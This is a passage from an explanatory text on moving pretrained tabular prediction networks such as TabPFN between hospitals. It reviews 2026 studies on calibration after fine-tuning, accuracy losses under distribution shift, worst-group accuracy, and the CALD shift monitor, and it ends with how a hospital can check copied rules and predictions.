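A hospital can reuse a network trained at another hospital by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new records. This can change many weights at once, so nobody can list what remains of the training from the first hospital.

Fine-tuning can also make the predicted probabilities worse. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports several pretrained networks' calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. On one benchmark, one type of fine-tuning raised the error of a network called TabICL from 0.037 to 0.203, while TabPFN's fell slightly, from 0.043 to 0.039.

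TabPFN can also work without further training. If the second hospital gives it the 500 local records, TabPFN bases its predictions on those and not on the first hospital's readmission rates. Problems arise when the second hospital has no outcomes yet and supplies the first hospital's records instead. In most pretraining tasks, the example records and the new cases come from the same process, so the network has had little training in handling differences between the two.

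Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested pretrained networks on three datasets where the new cases differed from the examples. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The drop was largest for predicting lead in children's blood at a different level of household poverty, and smallest for predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on other regions. Loza and colleagues write that every network did worse on the unfamiliar cases, but their chart of the gaps includes a few that did slightly better.

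A network's average accuracy can hide low accuracy for a particular group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares predictions within and between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. TabPFN-3.5 was 79.8 per cent accurate on average within a state and 78.3 per cent between states. For the worst-served group in Arizona, its accuracy was 59.1 per cent with Michigan's records and 59.6 per cent with Arizona's own, so the move between states caused very little of the low accuracy. A light adaptation of an earlier version of TabPFN raised the worst group's accuracy by about four points on average between states, but lowered it by more than five when the examples came from Massachusetts and the new cases from Michigan.

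Developers can also include such differences in the pretraining. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds half of its artificial training tasks from up to four related environments, for example with different outcome rates. Its network had the best average rank on all 11 of the paper's benchmark collections. In the artificial tasks, though, the examples and the new cases come from the same mixture of environments, which resembles pooling the records of several hospitals more than predicting for a hospital with no records.

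Pretrained networks seem to have more trouble with unseen groups than with later time periods. In *Beyond IID*, predicting for a later period was no longer a significant disadvantage once the analysis accounted for table size, but predicting for unseen groups still was. Like BeyondArena, the study by Loza and colleagues includes no rule-set learner, so it can't show whether rules would lose less accuracy.

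### Warning signs before the outcomes are known

A pretrained network can fail at a new hospital without any visible sign. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, report that accuracy fell by 15.6 points when the examples were heart patients from Cleveland and the new cases were Hungarian. They developed a monitor, CALD, that does not need the new patients' outcomes:

1. Set aside some patients from the original hospital whose outcomes are known.
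2. Take a batch of new patients and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Briefly retrain the last part of the network to predict the known outcomes correctly but contradict its own predictions for the new batch.
4. Measure the remaining error on the known outcomes.

If the new patients resemble the old ones, the two goals conflict and the error stays high. The network can meet both goals more easily if the patients differ, so the error is lower. CALD compares the error with the results of 50 trial runs on familiar patients and raises an alarm if it is among the lowest 5 per cent.

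CALD detected the change from Cleveland to Hungary in 71 per cent of the tests. It also raised many false alarms. On a dataset of diabetes readmissions, it raised an alarm at least 92 per cent of the time, even though the network's accuracy rose by 2.3 points after the shift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

If the same kinds of patients arrive but fewer of them return, their records look exactly as before, so no monitor can detect the change without outcome data. A study reviewed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reached this conclusion about networks like TabPFN. *TabDivER* (2026) points out that after such a change in the link between features and outcomes, past cases that closely resemble a new one may have outdated outcomes.

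### What a hospital can check

The second hospital can start checking the copied laws before it knows any outcomes. Nikita's colleagues there can read the definition of "earlier admission", compare how often each predicate holds in the two hospitals, and ask whether living alone means the same thing in a student town. Once they know the outcomes, they can test each law by counting and correct the ones that fail.

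The hospital staff can test a network on the same patients. If it gives the 40 patients with A and L an average risk of 0.60, the 14 readmissions are evidence against it, just as they are against the law. But the staff have to choose which groups to test, while a list of laws already includes the groups that mattered at the first hospital. If the prediction for a group fails the test, the network has no single number to correct, although the hospital can fine-tune it or add a correction to its output.

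A hospital that gives TabPFN its own records needs to test the predictions on other patients. If it held back 100 of its 500 records, only about eight of those patients would have both A and L, too few to test the predictions well for that group. It could instead hold back a different 100 records each time until it had tested every patient once. The new probability of 0.35 was calculated from the 40 patients with both A and L, so the hospital can test it only on later patients.
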